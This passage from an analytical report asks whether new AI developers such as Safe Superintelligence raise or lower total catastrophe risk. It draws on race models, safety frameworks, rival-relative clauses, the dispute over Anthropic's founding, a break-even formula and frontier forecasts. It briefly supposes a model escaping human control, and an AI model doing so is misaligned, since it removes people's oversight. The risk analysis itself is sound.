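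The calculation assumes that the laboratories share a fixed amount of danger. If each adds its own danger, individual laboratories can slow down as more join, but total risk still rises with each additional laboratory, up to five. Gan also gives all the laboratories equal computing power, which overstates a newcomer's resources. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a country that lags far behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

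A race between AI companies isn't inevitable in every theoretical model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two companies developing AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both companies race if the danger is slight. If it is great enough, racing is no longer in their interest, and they hold back without any agreement. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible.

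This restraint depends on each company seeing what the other has built. When companies can hide new capabilities for a while, one that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. A secretive newcomer such as Safe Superintelligence could therefore unsettle its rivals even if it is careful.

A new company also starts behind, which may tempt it to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely, or move one and a half steps for more money but with a higher risk of a setback later. Players took the unsafe option more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just taken it.

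This evidence is suggestive but weak. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed, and they found these patterns afterwards. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked their own winnings rather than a stranger's life.

### Precautions that rivals copy

A careful company could make up for the extra competition if other developers copied its precautions. Safety frameworks are the best example of such copying so far. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve name capabilities that would require stronger precautions, and eight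 set conditions for halting development. California has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. METR came up with the idea in 2023, and governments pressed companies to adopt it at the Seoul summit. OpenAI published its first framework only three months after Anthropic did, so it may already have been working on one. Anthropic probably made the practice spread faster, but we can't tell by how much. A newcomer that publishes a framework today would be one of many developers that have one.

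Safety research spreads more easily because one laboratory can publish a method that all the others can use. But rivals may speed up if they feel safer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

Safety research can also make products more attractive. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about safety helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. The method made the model more helpful and less offensive, and helped start the chatbot race.

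### Clauses about rivals' models

AI companies can copy each other's excuses for taking risks as well as their precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, examined thirteen safety frameworks. At least six allowed the company, more or less explicitly, to weigh the risk from its own models against what rivals had already released.

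Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". Under the October 2024 version, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some version of this exception in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April. OpenAI's had the most conditions. The company would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

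The companies reason that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds little risk. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that it usually holds. A terrorist may know only the famous model, or may get further by using two models together. Bad medical advice does more harm as more people receive it. If a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the risk.

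A careless newcomer could therefore do harm by giving other companies a reason under their written policies to weaken their own safeguards, but only if it released a model close to the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked on new versions of these policies, so an assessor should check the current wording.

### Money, staff and the next company

New companies bring more money into the race. FutureSearch counts about $17 billion raised by Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, AMI Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence combined. That is a little over half of what Anthropic raised in one round in February 2026, and some of the $17 billion would probably have gone into AI anyway. So far, the new companies' money accounts for a small part of the pressure on the leading developers.

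They also compete for people. FutureSearch's middle forecasts imply that by August 2027 these five companies and Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean started in August 2026, will employ about 44 former senior staff of the three biggest laboratories. A newcomer slows a careless developer down by hiring its best engineers, but may make it more careless by hiring its safety researchers. When Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic gained a cautious voice that OpenAI lost.

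Each new company also trains people who may leave to start another, as several former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done. The founders of a careful company can't control how careful those later companies will be.

### The dispute over Anthropic's founding

Anthropic is the obvious test because its founders left OpenAI to build a more careful rival. The company believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, and argues that, if so, it is better to have some developers at the frontier who worry about safety than to leave it to those who worry less. Anthropic adds that its researchers need strong models to study, and that governments and rivals take more notice of a company that has them.

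In a 2025 essay, the AI-safety advocate Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders had let early supporters believe the company would not push the AI frontier forward, and then did so. He also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken useful laws, and argued that its governance gives outsiders and staff little reason to trust it when the stakes are highest. Anthropic did press for changes that would have weakened a California safety bill in 2024, but it endorsed the state's framework law in 2025.

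Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened if Anthropic had not been founded. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company more careful, or lost the argument there and helped it move faster. Samin's complaint about broken expectations matters even if the founders' original reasoning was sound, because people supported a company they thought would add little to the race. By April 2026 Anthropic had the strongest model on the market. In Gan's calibration, a third laboratory adds 22 percentage points of risk, so its research and example would have to reduce risk by more than that to justify its entry.

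Fried and Reiter add that when a company with mission guardians gives up a dangerous project, a company without them can take it up. That supports Anthropic's claim that staying away from the frontier would achieve little. But it also means that Anthropic's restraint at the frontier achieves little unless rivals follow. For example, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

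Anthropic's founding was probably easier to justify than founding a similar company would be today. In 2021 hardly anyone had published rules for dangerous models, so one careful developer could still set an example. But Anthropic also added more to the race than a sixth or seventh developer would, so its founding may not have lowered total risk.

### The break-even probability

A short formula can combine these effects. Let p be the probability that the company acts carefully, as estimated from comparable companies and its own record. If it does, it removes an amount of risk b. If it doesn't, it adds an amount c. In either case the extra competition adds r. The expected change in total risk is

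(1 − p) × c + r − p × b,

and entry helps when this is below zero, which means when

p > (c + r) ÷ (b + c).

The amounts can be in any unit, such as percentage points of catastrophe risk. Nobody has measured them, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

| Situation | b | c | r | Entry helps if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 53% |
| The company adds no competition | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
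| Rivals take up half of what it gives up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Rivals copy its precautions | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Its carelessness would add little | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 36% |
| Competition adds as much risk as care removes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Never |

For a typical newcomer, p was about 25%, with a range from 10% to 40% depending on the comparison. 25% is well below the 53% needed in the starting case, and also below the 33% needed if the newcomer adds no competition. A typical newcomer meets the threshold only if rivals copy its precautions, and then only barely. For a company that has already made a substantial sacrifice for safety, p reaches 50%, which is enough if it adds no competition but slightly too low in the starting case.

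The last row of the table corresponds to the bus company whose drivers never speed. If r is as large as b, being certain that a company will behave well isn't enough to show that it lowers total risk, so more research into its founders' characters can't settle the question.

The value of c depends on the kind of danger. It may be close to zero for crimes that an existing model already makes just as easy, but is probably much larger for loss of human control.

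### The chance of reaching the frontier

So far the formula assumes that the company succeeds, but most new developers may not. FutureSearch has forecast when six of them will first have a frontier model. It defines this as a model in the top five on a recognised index or, if the company releases nothing, one that independent experts judge to be in that class.

| Company | One chance in ten by | Even chance by | Nine chances in ten by |
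|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | June 2028 | October 2031 | Never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | Never |
| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | Never |
| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | Never |

"Never" in the last column means that the company has at least a 10% chance of never getting there. The ranges are so wide because only two of the six companies have released a foundation model, and neither model is close to the top. Reflection AI's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when fifth place required 54, and Thinking Machines' Inkling scores about 25. AMI Labs could succeed on its own terms without showing up in this forecast, because it isn't building the kind of language model the index tests.

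If every effect of the company depends on its reaching the frontier, a low chance of success shrinks them all equally and leaves the break-even probability unchanged. But some competition starts earlier, when the company raises money and hires people. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.3 comes at that stage and the other 0.25 only at the frontier. If q is the chance of getting there, then entry helps when

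p > (c + 0.25 + 0.05 ÷ q) ÷ (b + c).

With the starting values for b and c, the threshold is 57% when q is 50%, 67% when q is 20% and 83% when q is 10%. A company that will probably fail therefore needs a better character to justify its entry, because it causes early competition even if it fails but does good only if it succeeds.

On the other hand, a developer that is less likely to reach the frontier does less harm. Safe Superintelligence had the highest p of the four newcomers, at an estimated 33%. With these values, it would add about 0.31 to total risk if it were certain to reach the frontier, but only about 0.08 if its chance of doing so (q) were 10%.

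The right value of q depends on when the danger comes. FutureSearch's dates imply that Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines each have a little over a one in ten chance of reaching the frontier by the end of 2028, and that the other three have less. By around 2031, when FutureSearch expects superhuman AI, the first three have roughly even chances. If superhuman AI does arrive then, a laboratory that reaches the frontier in 2038 will be too late to affect the most dangerous years. These forecasts could easily be too pessimistic about any one company. Few people in 2021, for example, would have given Anthropic good odds of overtaking OpenAI.

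A company can also do some good before it reaches the frontier, for example by publishing safety research on smaller models. If that research lowers risk by 0.05 whatever else happens, it offsets the risk from early competition, and the threshold falls to 50% however small q is. A funder could make such research a condition of the first grant, when the company still needs the money and has no product to delay.
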